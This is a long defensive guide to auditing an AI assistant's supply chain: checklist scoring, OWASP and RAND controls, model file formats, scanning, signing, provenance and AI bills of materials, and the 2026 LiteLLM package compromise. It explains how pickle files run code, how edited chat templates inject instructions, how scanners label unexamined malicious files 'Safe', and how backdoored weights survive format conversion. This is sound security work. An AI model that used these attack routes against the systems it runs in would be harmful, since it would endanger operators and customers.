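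Giving the item more weight doesn't solve the problem. If item 3 counts five times as much as any other, the maximum score rises to 54 and the assistant gets 47/54, or 87%, which is below the limit. But the team can then fix the other two failures, which may be trivial, and leave the adapter unfixed. The score becomes 49/54, or 91%, and the assistant passes. Each easy item the team adds to the checklist makes this worse, because it reduces the serious item's share of the score.

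A mandatory item is one whose failure blocks approval whatever the total. The assistant now fails at 94%, and it would fail at 98%.

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, show the same problem in real projects. They examined fixed snapshots of five open-source AI projects and scored each control from 0 to 3, using evidence such as dependency lists and build logs. Fixed rules then turned the scores into a feasibility rating for each attack technique in MITRE ATLAS. In one experiment, they raised a chosen group of controls to the full score and recalculated. The overall risk index fell from 198 to 184 for KServe, a program for serving models, and from 324 to 266 for the Cassava Example project. The risk from the worst technique did not change, because the controls that would have stopped it were outside the chosen group.

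That experiment changed the projects' scores but not the projects themselves, so it shows more about how totals behave than about how much safer the projects could become. The behavior of totals is what matters for a decision rule, though, because a total can improve while the easiest route for an attacker stays open.

Some reviewers rate each risk instead of counting passes. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) multiplies likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and rates a score of 20 or more as critical, 12 to 19 as high, 6 to 11 as medium and 5 or less as low. In its test of a chatbot in a sandbox, prompt injection scored 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and the product of 20 made it critical. A reviewer who put the likelihood at 3 would have rated it high, with a score of 15. The paper acknowledges that the scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgement and that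 different analysts may disagree.

The scale has a more serious weakness for supply chains. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz give a likelihood of 1 to attacks that need large resources and have no public tools, such as weight poisoning. Even with the maximum impact of 5, such an attack scores only 5, which is rated low. If the invented retailer fixed only risks rated medium or above, it would never have to examine the adapter for poisoning. The likelihood of 1 is also doubtful for an adapter from a public hub, where an attacker might only need to publish a file that people want to use.

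The retailer should make an item mandatory if one failure is enough to cause harm that it won't accept. Item 3 meets this test because loading one file could give an attacker control of the server. Item 7 doesn't, because a model without a maintainer usually becomes a problem slowly, and the retailer has time to replace it. The retailer shouldn't make every item mandatory, because if all 50 can stop a launch, managers will soon start granting exceptions, and after a while they may grant one for item 3.

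The decision rule also has to deal with missing evidence. Suppose that the assistant passes 47 items and the fallback's supplier doesn't reply about the other three. If the reviewer removes the unanswered items from the total, the assistant scores 47/47, or 100%, and the supplier has gained by staying silent. If they count as failures, it scores 94%. The invented retailer could write its rule like this:

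- Approve the assistant if every mandatory item passes and at least 90% of the other items pass.
- Count an item without evidence as a failure.
- If a mandatory item fails, switch off the part it concerns until a new test passes. If the assistant can't run safely without that part, switch off the assistant.
- Give every other failure an owner and a date.
- Allow only the head of security to grant an exception, in writing and for at most 30 days.

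The retailer needs to settle this before testing because people who have seen a result tend to justify it. A team that scores 88% and plans to launch on Monday can easily persuade itself that 85% was always a sensible limit. Huang and colleagues record all their scoring choices in one versioned policy, so anyone can see whether two assessments used the same rules. A smaller organisation would get much the same benefit from a dated document signed by its head of security.

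### Ready-made items from OWASP

Reviewers can start from OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) instead of writing every item from scratch. It is a set of testable requirements, free for developers, auditors and buyers. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters.

OWASP's *序文* (preface), on a Japanese translation site, sets out how the project writes requirements. Each requirement begins with "Verify that" and must concern the AI parts of a system, reduce an identified risk, and be something a reviewer can check objectively by testing, inspection or audit. The preface also describes a column that shows whether the developer, the verifier or both are responsible.

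Requirement C9.4.3, in the chapter on agents, is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Credentials are the keys or passwords a program uses to prove its identity. In the invented assistant, they would include the key that the gateway presents to the refund tool. The requirement is much better than "credentials are secure", because a reviewer can ask for the schedule and the log of changes. But replacing the key every ten years would also satisfy the wording, so the reviewer still has to add a pass condition, for example that the retailer replaces the key every 90 days and the log shows the last two replacements. AISVS therefore covers most of step 4 and leaves part of step 5 to the reviewer.

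OWASP has a separate wiki that helps with step 5. It covers all 191 requirements in 60 pages and describes the threats behind each one, how to check it and what evidence to collect. It also notes where the available tools are immature. A reviewer should read these notes before making a requirement mandatory, because it would be unreasonable to refuse a product for failing a test that nobody can yet carry out reliably.

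Every requirement has one of three levels, and the organisation chooses a target level for the system. Level 1 is for all AI applications, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that are in production, serve customers or process personal data. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, regulated industries and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks. OWASP recommend at least Level 2 for most production systems. The invented assistant talks to customers and reads their orders, so Level 2 suits it. A bank running the same assistant would have reason to aim for Level 3.

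The retailer could still take a few Level 3 requirements for the refund tool, since an attacker could use it to get money. The checklist also needs to mark mandatory items separately, because a level indicates how much assurance a system needs, while the mark determines what happens when a particular check fails. The mark may therefore belong on some Level 1 requirements but not on every Level 3 requirement.

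The chapters don't match the entries on the risk lists one to one. Chapter 6 covers the supply chain for models, but a reviewer working on the supply chain entry will also need chapter 1 on training data, chapter 3 on changes to models, and chapter 10 if the application connects to its tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Some items have to come from elsewhere, because OWASP leaves general application security to an older standard, the ASVS, and governance to other frameworks. Of the eight items above, the one about the fallback's contract is the least likely to have an equivalent in AISVS.

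Buyers can use the requirements too. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Mark Beard, a consultant at the assurance company LRQA, recommends that procurement teams cite specific requirements when they assess suppliers. A supplier has less room for vague reassurance when answering a numbered requirement than when answering a question about "AI security". Beard also warns against treating the standard as an annual checklist, though he has an interest in more frequent checks because LRQA sells security testing.

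A citation of a requirement should include the version, as in OWASP's preferred form, v1.0-C9.4.3, because an identifier without a version refers to the latest text. Even a minor version can add, remove or substantially change requirements. The structure has already changed once. A March 2026 copy of the translated preface refers to 14 chapters, while the released version has 12, so a contract from that spring that cites only "C9.4.3" may now refer to a different requirement. The citation should also name the standard, because OWASP announced a separate Agent Control Standard on 2 September 2026.

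### RAND's ranked controls

A second ready-made source, *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* by Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, also shows which controls to put first. RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, published it on 12 February 2026. The user answers questions about a system, and the tool suggests controls for it. Hodgson and colleagues don't offer it as a replacement for compliance frameworks or expert advice.

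The guide's tables match each control to the threats it should reduce. The threats come from three OWASP lists (for language model applications, machine learning and APIs) and from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a research group. According to the section that Transcend's *The AI Threat Landscape* reproduces, RAND organises the threats around BIML's classification and describes six common kinds of attack as a baseline rather than a full survey.

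The rows need more detail before they can serve as checklist items. One control in RAND's *Deploy*, the table of controls for model weights, is "Regularly verify and validate the integrity of model weights". A reviewer would have to decide which files this covers and how often counts as regular. The next row is closer to a checklist item because it names hashes, checksums and digital signatures as the methods. That row corresponds to item 2 for the invented assistant.

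#### Old numbers

RAND matches that row to "LLM05: Supply Chain Vulnerabilities". The number comes from OWASP's 2023 edition, and OWASP has since reassigned the numbers.

| Code | 2023 edition, as in RAND's tables | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| LLM04 | Model denial of service | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
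| LLM05 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| LLM10 | Model theft | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

The numbers in the LLM codes were already out of date when RAND published the tool, because the 2025 edition was current by then. RAND put a year on the API codes ("API1:2023") but not on the LLM codes, so readers can't tell from an LLM code which edition it comes from.

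If a reviewer copies the codes into a checklist for the 2026 edition, the file check moves from supply chain to poisoning. This mistake is easy to miss because checking a file for tampering is related to poisoning. The result is more absurd for LLM10, the code on 16 of the 19 controls for model weights. A spreadsheet that joined the two lists by number would put those 16 controls, such as locked doors and encrypted disks, under improper output handling, though none of them affects what other software does with the model's answers. Matching by name or writing the year beside every code avoids the problem.

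#### One threat under three names

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* ranks controls by how much risk they might reduce. Each control's score is a weighted sum of the OWASP and BIML threats it addresses, with each threat weighted by its importance. RAND's explanation doesn't include the weights or any correction for threats that overlap.

This correction matters because the lists overlap a great deal. Copying a model is called "model theft" in OWASP's 2023 list, "model stealing" in its machine learning list and "model extraction" in BIML's. All 16 of the controls above list both theft and stealing, and six also list extraction. The names aren't perfect synonyms, since an attacker can copy the model's file or rebuild the model from its answers, but a merged list can still credit a control three times for much the same benefit.

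Two rows from RAND's table show how this can change the order. RAND matches backing up the model weights to theft, stealing, extraction and supply chain attack. It matches scanning and patching systems to misconfiguration and to supply chain under two names. This example uses invented risk weights of 3 for theft under any of its names, 4 for supply chain and 4 for misconfiguration.

| Method | Back up model weights | Scan and patch systems | Which comes first |
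|---|---|---|---|
| Count every name | 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 13 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | Backups |
| Count each threat once | 3 + 4 = 7 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Patching |
| Count each threat once, with theft at 0 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Patching |

The reviewer corrects a weighted sum by grouping the names that describe the same threat and adding the weight once for each group. The last row of the table applies to the invented retailer's main model. Anyone can download that model from a public hub, so its theft would cost the retailer nothing.

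A weighted sum also depends on whether each match makes sense. RAND justifies backups by saying they help prevent theft and ensure recovery after a compromise. They do help with recovery, but an extra copy of the model weights gives a thief another place to steal them from. A reviewer who stopped crediting backups with preventing theft would rank them well below patching under almost any weighting.

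The published order gives some clues about RAND's weights. The design-phase tables in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* rank penetration testing first among the controls for algorithms, although it covers only three threats. Encryption with access control ranks second and covers five, including theft under all three of its names, so RAND can't have ranked the controls simply by counting threats. The order could mean that RAND gave prompt injection a large weight or that it counted theft only once.

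The ranking of the data controls is harder to explain. Continuous monitoring comes first and restricted access fourth, although RAND matches both to the same three threats. It matches the second and third controls to different threats. If the score depended only on the listed threats, all four controls would have to tie. A tie is possible, but it seems more likely that something else affects the order. Either way, an auditor couldn't reproduce the ranking or defend it to someone who disagreed.

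#### One control in several tables

Controls can also appear more than once. RAND divide the life of a system into four phases (design, develop, deploy and operate) and deliberately repeat 11 of their 15 families of controls in all four, because the same safeguard may need different work in each phase. This repetition is useful to developers, but it can inflate the score if an auditor turns every row into an item. For example, the instruction to keep a central inventory of models appears in the same words in the table for model weights and in two tables in RAND's *Operate*, one for internal and one for external products. If the invented retailer turned all three rows into items, its single inventory could count as three passes.

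A control that addresses more threats isn't necessarily more important either. RAND match conversation monitoring to 19 threats in the table for internal products, and the check on model files to four in the other table. RAND rank controls within each phase, so they don't compare these two directly, but a reviewer who merged the tables and counted threats would put monitoring far ahead. For the invented assistant, monitoring would come too late to stop a malicious adapter, because the adapter's code would run when the server loaded the file, before any customer typed anything.

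RAND describes its ranking as a starting point and notes that an organisation's own risks may differ. Used that way, the tables are a good source of controls that a reviewer might otherwise forget, such as limits on who can enter the server room. The reviewer should take the controls without the ranking or the codes, and put each one through steps 4 to 7 like any other cause.

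## Checking model files and where they came from

Items 1 to 5 of the invented assistant's supply chain checklist concern files that the retailer downloaded. A reviewer can check them in six steps: identify the exact file, check its format, scan it, verify its hash and signature, read the record of how its maker produced it, and complete its entry in the AI bill of materials (AIBOM), the machine-readable inventory in item 1. Identifying the exact file comes first because every later result applies only to that file.

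### The exact file and revision

A model on a public hub has a name, usually the account name followed by the model name, and a history of revisions. Each revision has a commit hash, a long string that software computes from the files and their history. A program that downloads a model by name alone usually gets the newest revision, so the publisher can change what the retailer runs without anyone at the retailer changing the code. Hugging Face, one of the most popular hubs, therefore advises developers to pin a revision, which means writing its commit hash into the code that downloads the model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) point out in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* that nothing enforces this advice.

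Pinning also protects against the reuse of abandoned names. Suppose the adapter's maker deletes its account and the hub lets someone else register the old name. The newcomer can upload a different adapter at the same address. If the retailer's servers download the adapter by name whenever they start, they will get the newcomer's file at the next restart, even though the retailer's code hasn't changed. With a pinned revision, the download fails instead, because in practice the newcomer can't produce different files with the same commit hash. A failed download could stop the assistant from starting, so the retailer should also keep its own copy of the approved files.

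The publisher can point a branch name such as "main" or a version label at different files, so neither is a pin. The reviewer also needs to find every place where the code loads something. One project that Nguyen and colleagues examined loaded a base model and an adapter in separate calls. The invented assistant would probably do the same, so it needs two pins.

Passing this check shows which files the review covers and that the next download will deliver the same ones. It doesn't show that the retailer chose the right files. Attackers publish models under names that resemble popular ones, and if the retailer pins a revision of an impostor model, every download will deliver the impostor's files. Pinning also keeps old flaws, so someone has to decide when to move to a newer revision.

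### The format, and the code around the weights

A pickle file can run code because it contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and the loading program carries them out. Some instructions make the program call a Python function named in the file, because some objects need a function to rebuild them. Whoever wrote the file chose that function, and could have chosen one that runs a command on the computer. The command would run while the file loads, with all the access that the loading program has.

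The safetensors format leaves out the instructions that a pickle file contains. A safetensors file starts with a list of the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the numbers. The loader only copies the numbers into memory, so the file can't run code unless the loader has a bug. The format doesn't change the numbers, though, so a backdoor in the weights survives as easily as it would in a pickle file.

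PyTorch, a common library for building and running models, also has a `weights_only` setting that limits what it will load from a pickle to blocks of numbers and simple values. The invented retailer could use this setting on an isolated machine to load the adapter and save it again as safetensors. The new file would have a different hash, so the retailer should record both hashes and who converted the file.

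The name of a format or setting is weak evidence that loading a model is safe. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared how five popular machine learning libraries load models and how five hubs protect their users. They then searched the source code of two tools presented as secure ways to load complete models. One was the "safe mode" of Keras, a library for neural networks, and the other was Skops, which saves models built with the library scikit-learn. Both tools describe a model in JSON, a plain text format for data. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, three in each tool, and each flaw let a crafted file run code during loading.

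Although JSON can't run code itself, both tools use it to determine which Python objects to rebuild, so a gap in their checks can have the same result as a malicious pickle. Google's security team told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". The developers have fixed all six flaws, the last of them in Keras 3.11.3 and Skops 0.13.0. A reviewer who is told "we load it in safe mode" should therefore ask which version is installed. The researchers didn't test safetensors, so the six flaws aren't evidence against it.

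The same researchers surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. When shown Keras code with safe mode off, 44 said they were worried about the file running code. With safe mode on, only 8 were. The researchers recruited this small sample through social media and direct contacts, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. But the drop is large enough that a reviewer shouldn't accept an engineer's confidence in a setting as evidence that the setting works.

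Even when the weights are in safetensors, other parts of the download can run code or change what the model reads:

- **Custom loading code.** Some models need Python code that the standard library doesn't have, so the publisher puts it in the repository next to the weights. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, can run that code if the developer sets `trust_remote_code` to true. Nguyen and colleagues found 48 places where developers had done this while loading a model that a scanner had flagged.
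- **Configuration.** A configuration file tells the library what kind of model to build and with which settings. Research that Nguyen and colleagues cite found malicious configurations that trigger code during loading while the model file itself stays unchanged.
- **Chat template.** This is a small program that arranges the system prompt and the customer's messages into the single text that the model reads. Someone who edits it can add an instruction to every conversation, or only to those that contain a certain word, without changing any weights. Some formats, such as GGUF, can store the template in the same file as the weights.

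For item 3, the reviewer should therefore list every file in the download, confirm that `trust_remote_code` is off, and have someone read the chat template, which usually takes a few minutes. If the model needs custom code to run, a developer has to review that code like any other program from a stranger, and the retailer has to pin it as well. A pass means that the files have no known way to run code on the server when it loads them, but it doesn't show how the model will respond to a refund request.

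### Scanning

File scanners mostly look for patterns that their developers already associate with attacks, much like antivirus software. Hugging Face checks uploaded files with a general antivirus program, a pickle scanner, and scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. It then shows users the most severe result as a single label.

Digregorio and colleagues tested these scanners with the hub's permission. Several weeks after the six flaws became public, they uploaded files that exploited them, along with five simple Keras models for comparison. Seven of the eleven files opened a command shell when loaded, and the other four were harmless.

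| Uploaded files | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 malicious files | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 harmless files | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The two malicious files labeled "Safe" were both in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. One scanner reported "not a model", another "not a pickle" and the other two "no issue", and the hub combined these results into "Safe". The two harmless files labeled "Unsafe" contained a type of layer that can hold code, although in these files it did nothing. The researchers chose the eleven files themselves, so the table doesn't give an error rate for the whole hub, but it shows that a file can be labeled "Safe" when no scanner was able to examine it.

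Attackers can also get past a scanner that supports the format. In December 2025, reports described flaws that let malicious PyTorch models past PickleScan, a scanner for pickle files. Nguyen and colleagues cite those reports along with academic work that also concluded that attackers can get past current scanners.

The reviewer should record the scanner, its version, the date, and whether it supports the file's format. A clean result means that this scanner found no known attack on that day. The reviewer should investigate a warning rather than automatically reject the file, because the scanners flagged half of the harmless files in the test. The scan adds little for the invented adapter, because Item 3 forbids pickles whatever the scan result, and a scanner for malicious code has almost nothing to find once the retailer has converted the adapter to safetensors.

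### Hashes and signatures

A file's hash is a short string computed from its contents. Changing a single weight produces a different hash. If the hash of the file on the live server matches the one from the publisher, the file is almost certainly identical to the published one. However, a hash on the same page as the download is weak protection, because anyone who took over the page could replace both. The reviewer should get the hash by another route, such as the publisher's own website, or check a signature.

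A model usually consists of several files, and checking a separate signature for each would be awkward. OpenSSF Model Signing, a standard format for model signatures, covers them all with one signature. The procedure below follows *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, and the verification advice in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI).

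1. The publisher computes a hash for each file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the files for turning text into tokens).
2. The publisher puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with a private key.
3. The publisher distributes the signature as a separate file, which leaves the model files unchanged.
4. The reviewer decides whose signature to expect, and checks that this person or organisation made it.
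5. The reviewer recomputes the hashes of the files on the server and compares them with the signed list. The model passes only if every hash matches.

A careless reviewer could easily skip step 4. The format accepts keys and certificates that people create themselves, so someone who tampered with the adapter could sign it with a new key and produce a mathematically valid signature. The pass condition must therefore name the expected signer. Google, which helped develop the signing software, recommends the Sigstore service. Sigstore ties each signature to a login identity, so developers don't have to look after long-lived keys. It also records signatures in a public log, where a publisher could notice one made in its name without permission.

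The reviewer should also look for files in the folder that are not on the signed list. If someone added a loading script after the publisher signed the list, the hashes of the listed files would still match.

Signing a model's files makes later changes detectable but cannot reveal earlier tampering. Suppose an intruder alters a model's weights on Tuesday and the publisher signs the files on Wednesday. Every check passes, because the publisher signed the altered files. If the intruder had instead changed the copy on the hub on Thursday, the check would have failed. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible. It also recommends verifying the files both after download and just before loading, in case someone alters them on the buyer's own server.

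Early signing still can't help if an attacker poisoned the training data, since the first copy of the weights is already harmful. Google similarly say that users can trust a signed model provided nobody compromised the infrastructure that trained it. CoSAI say that a signature doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A pass on item 2 therefore shows that the main model's files are the ones its publisher signed, but the retailer still has to decide whether to trust the publisher.

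### Provenance records

A provenance record describes how the publisher made the file, which is part of what a signature leaves out. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, say that a good record of a training run would include the dataset versions, training code, software environment, main settings, start and end times, and hashes of the files the run produced.

The output hashes matter most to a reviewer, who can use them to check that the record describes the file on the server. Without them, someone could publish one model's impressive record beside a different model.

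A signed record can still be false. CoSAI treats it as a claim by an identifiable party. The buyer decides whether to trust that party, and trusts it less if a claim turns out to be wrong. For an auditor, the record is therefore a supplier statement, but a better one than most because it shows who made it and which file it covers. The same applies to other signed claims. A signed test score, for example, shows that the publisher reported the score, but someone else would have to rerun the test to confirm it.

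Records also differ in how easily their makers can falsify them. If the adapter's maker types a list of datasets into a web page, it can leave one out without anyone noticing. If the training system writes the record automatically and a separate service signs it, a dishonest employee would have to tamper with more to falsify it. So the reviewer should ask who or what produced the record, as well as who signed it.

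For item 5, a record that names every dataset behind version 1.2 would give the reviewer a list to trace. The reviewer should also check which base model the record names. If the maker trained the adapter for a different revision of the main model, the two may not work together as intended, and any test results in the record apply to a combination the retailer doesn't run.

### The AI bill of materials

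The AIBOM brings together the results of the earlier checks. Each model's entry should give its revision, hashes, format, publisher, licence, base model and datasets. The AIBOM is most useful after the audit. If someone finds a backdoor in a dataset next year, the retailer can search the AIBOM for the dataset's name and learn within minutes whether the assistant is affected.

Free tools can generate an AIBOM from a model's page on a hub, but they can't supply information the publisher never wrote down. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (July 2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman measured how much is missing. They collected records of 2,942,466 public models, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran OWASP's AIBOM generator on each. The generator also scores every AIBOM out of 100 for completeness.

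The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7. The individual fields show where the gaps are.

| Information | Share of AIBOMs that contain it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a source code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
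| Description with more than placeholder text | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |

A supplier who reports a completeness score of 50 has shown very little, because a model with hardly any documentation gets almost half of the points. The lowest score was 46.6, partly because 20 points are for basic fields, such as the format's name and a serial number, which were present in every AIBOM. The score also depends mostly on whether a field has any content. Nearly every AIBOM had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were meaningful.

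Some of the gaps may come from the generator rather than the publishers. It seems unlikely that none of the publishers of 97,940 models described the intended use, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. The results are best read as showing what a buyer gets from this tool on this hub. Someone could separate the two causes by reading a few hundred model pages by hand and counting how often the tool missed information that was on the page.

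Models with one kind of documentation also tend to have others. Datasets were named for 64.93% of models whose AIBOM linked to a research paper, compared with 35.35% of the others. A missing paper is a reason to expect item 5 to take longer, but it doesn't prove that the data is bad.

The invented retailer can use a generated AIBOM as a first draft, then add the hashes, the exact revisions and whatever it learns from the adapter's maker. Passing item 1 shows that the retailer knows which parts are running, but it doesn't assure their quality, because an AIBOM can describe a malicious adapter accurately and in full.

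### How flagged models stay in use

The inventory also helps when a warning arrives after a file is already in use. Nguyen and colleagues studied how far models with known warnings had spread. They started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that Protect AI's public database had flagged by January 2026, for example because loading them could run code. They searched for the models' exact names in public code on GitHub and in web applications hosted by Hugging Face, and used Hugging Face's records to find other models built from them.

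| Where the flagged models appeared | Number of flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| As the base of other models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models with 22,963 downloads |
| Web applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

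These figures measure possible exposure, not successful attacks. A name in a file doesn't prove that anyone runs the code, and the flagged model with the most references was one Hugging Face itself uses for testing. Some of the flags may also be false alarms like those in the scanner test. But a search for exact names misses programs that assemble the name while they run, and it can't cover private code.

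A warning on a model doesn't automatically pass to the models derived from it. Only 43 of the 419 derived models had a flag of their own, though more could have the same problem. Developers had built 24 models from one sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. Only four of the 24 had moved to safetensors, and most hadn't been scanned. If a supplier offers a fine-tuned model with a clean record, the reviewer should still look up the model it came from.

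Nguyen and colleagues also examined how developers load the flagged models. They converted 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories into graphs of how data moves through the code, then used an algorithm to extract the most common structures. None of these structures included a hash or signature check. When the code checked a condition before loading, it did so for a practical reason, such as finding out whether the file was already on the disk.

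This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon, but it doesn't show that nobody does them. The algorithm returns the most frequent patterns, so the results could easily miss a few careful projects.

The researchers also examined how code loaded 289 of the flagged models, and concluded that 553 of 554 loading paths exposed the known problem. That count may be too high, because it includes 16 Keras paths counted as vulnerable because the developer hadn't set safe mode. According to the Keras documentation that Digregorio and colleagues quote, safe mode is on by default, so leaving the setting out doesn't turn it off. The same question arises for PyTorch, where the default for `weights_only` depends on the installed version. An auditor who finds a loading call without a safety setting should check the version before calling it a failure.

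### A gate for signed claims

Hugging Face shows its warnings on the model's page, but the developer's code downloads the file without anyone visiting that page. One remedy is to check files automatically when they enter the organisation. Tan and colleagues propose a "promotion gate" that every model, adapter, dataset and package must pass before engineers can train with it or deploy it.

The gate takes in a file and signed claims about how its maker produced it and how to use it safely. It checks the format, verifies any signatures and provenance records, and scans the file. If the organisation already monitors running programs, the gate can also use what that monitoring detects, such as an attempt by the file to contact an outside server. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the file and records the reasons.

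When a file comes without signed claims, the gate described by Tan and colleagues relies on scanning and safe loading, and quarantines the file if the evidence is too weak. In their worked example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public hub in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and reports what would fix the problem, such as repackaging the model in a safer format. It would handle the invented adapter the same way.

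It is not yet known how well the gate works, because the four-page position paper reports no results. The planned evaluation would test the gate against three kinds of attack: a compromised package, a malicious model file and a backdoored model. Coverage would be the share of attack steps at which at least one of the gate's policies responds.

Coverage alone would be a misleading measure. A gate that quarantined every unsigned file would score very well on it but be almost useless, because engineers who had to release nearly every file by hand would soon stop reading the reasons. The plan also includes false alarms on harmless files and the number of policy exceptions, which will show whether people could tolerate the gate. The paper acknowledges that static analysis can't fully detect subtle backdoors.

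A smaller organisation doesn't need to wait for the results. The hypothetical retailer could write a short script that blocks the deployment of any model file whose hash isn't on a list of approved files, and let only the reviewer add to the list. This would enforce the first check and preserve the results of the others.

### Results for the assistant's model and adapter

The table gives invented results for both downloads.

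| Check | Main model | Adapter version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| File and revision | Pass: the code contains a commit hash, and the retailer has its own copy. | Fail: the code asks for the newest revision. |
| Format | Pass: the weights are in safetensors, there is no custom code, and an engineer has read the chat template. | Fail: the file is a pickle. |
| Scan | No warning | No warning, from a scanner that supports pickles |
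| Hash and signature | Pass: the expected publisher signed the list, and every file matches. | No signature. The hash matches the one on the hub, which shows only that the download is complete. |
| Provenance record | The publisher describes the training data in general terms. | None. The maker hasn't named its datasets. |
| AIBOM entry | Complete except for the datasets | Lacks the licence, datasets and base model |

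The main model passes items 2 and 3, but the adapter fails item 3 and has to stay disabled until it passes. An engineer can fix the failure in a day by converting the adapter to safetensors, pinning the revision and recording the new hash.

Item 5 is harder to fix, because only the maker knows which datasets it used. The item isn't mandatory, so the retailer could switch the converted adapter back on if enough other items pass. The file could no longer run code on the server, but the adapter would still influence when the assistant pays refunds of up to $200, and nobody at the retailer would know what data it was trained on. Making item 5 mandatory now would mean changing the rule after seeing the result, but the retailer has a good reason to make it mandatory in the next review for any adapter that can affect the refund tool.

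## Checking packages, tool servers and hosted models, and when to check again

Item 6 of the invented retailer's checklist is a check for known serious vulnerabilities in the gateway package on the day of the review. In March 2026 attackers put malware into LiteLLM, a real package that does the same job as the retailer's gateway. They had probably got in through a vulnerability scanner. A scan of LiteLLM on the morning of the attack would have found nothing, because nobody knew about the malware yet.

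### How a scanner led to LiteLLM

The scanner was Trivy, an open-source tool from Aqua Security that many developers run automatically with every software build. The timeline combines Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* and the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. FutureSearch is a company that reported the malware to PyPI. Times are in UTC.

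| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | Attackers exploit a mistake in Trivy's automated build system and steal an access token. |
| 1 March | Trivy's team discloses the theft and replaces its credentials, but misses some. |
| 19 March, about 17:43 | The attackers redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of trivy-action, an add-on for automated builds, to malicious code. They also release a malicious Trivy 0.69.4. |
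| 24 March, 10:39 | They publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI. |
| 24 March, 10:52 | They publish LiteLLM 1.82.8. |
| 24 March, about 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM, if its count of 2 hours 32 minutes starts at 10:39. |

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, blame three weaknesses in their build process. All the steps shared one environment, that environment held long-lived passwords for publishing releases, and the scanning step ran Trivy without pinning its version. They believe a malicious copy of Trivy read the passwords during a scan, and the attackers then uploaded the two bad versions straight to PyPI. The main branch on GitHub stayed clean, so a buyer who read the source code there would not have found the problem with the PyPI package.

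The scan would have looked normal because, according to Aqua Security, lines 4 to 105 of the altered add-on's script stole secrets and the rest ran the real scan. The attackers also copied the authors, dates and messages of the original changes, and GitHub displayed "Immutable" badges beside the altered labels.

Of the two bad versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 ran its malware when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway code. Version 1.82.8 contained a file that Python runs every time it starts, so installing the package was enough. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the malware looked for, including cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, where many applications keep their keys. Willison's (2026) list also includes command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. At the invented retailer, the gateway's secrets would include the key it uses to access the refund tool.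 A thief with that key could request refunds without sending the model a message.

### How many installations were exposed

The published figures differ. Snyk, which sells security tools, adds a fourth estimate in *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026).

| Source | Time available | Downloads of the bad versions |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
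| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |
| Snyk | About 3 hours | Not given |

PyPI's figure for the time deserves the most weight because PyPI carried out the quarantine. PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, which rules out the shorter estimates. FutureSearch puts the quarantine at 11:25, before that report arrived.

The download counts from FutureSearch and PyPI are closer than they seem, at about 1,020 and 780 a minute respectively. Neither measures the number of victims, because an automated build can download the same package many times a day, and one copy in a company's internal cache can reach many machines without another download. FutureSearch goes too far in treating 23,142 installations of version 1.82.8 as 23,142 separate environments.

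The disagreement matters to a team checking whether it was affected. LiteLLM tells users to check anything installed between 10:39 and 16:00, but the two community-contributed scripts on the same page search only up to 12:44 by default. According to PyPI, the bad versions were still available for almost half an hour after that, so a team that ran a script unchanged could have missed an infected build.

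### Which ordinary checks would have helped

| Checklist item | Effect for a company using LiteLLM | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Exact versions and hashes for every package | Prevents the installation | Nobody updates the list during the attack |
| A three-day delay before adopting releases | Prevents the installation | Someone else finds the malware within three days |
| Narrow credentials | Limits the harm | The stolen keys can do little |
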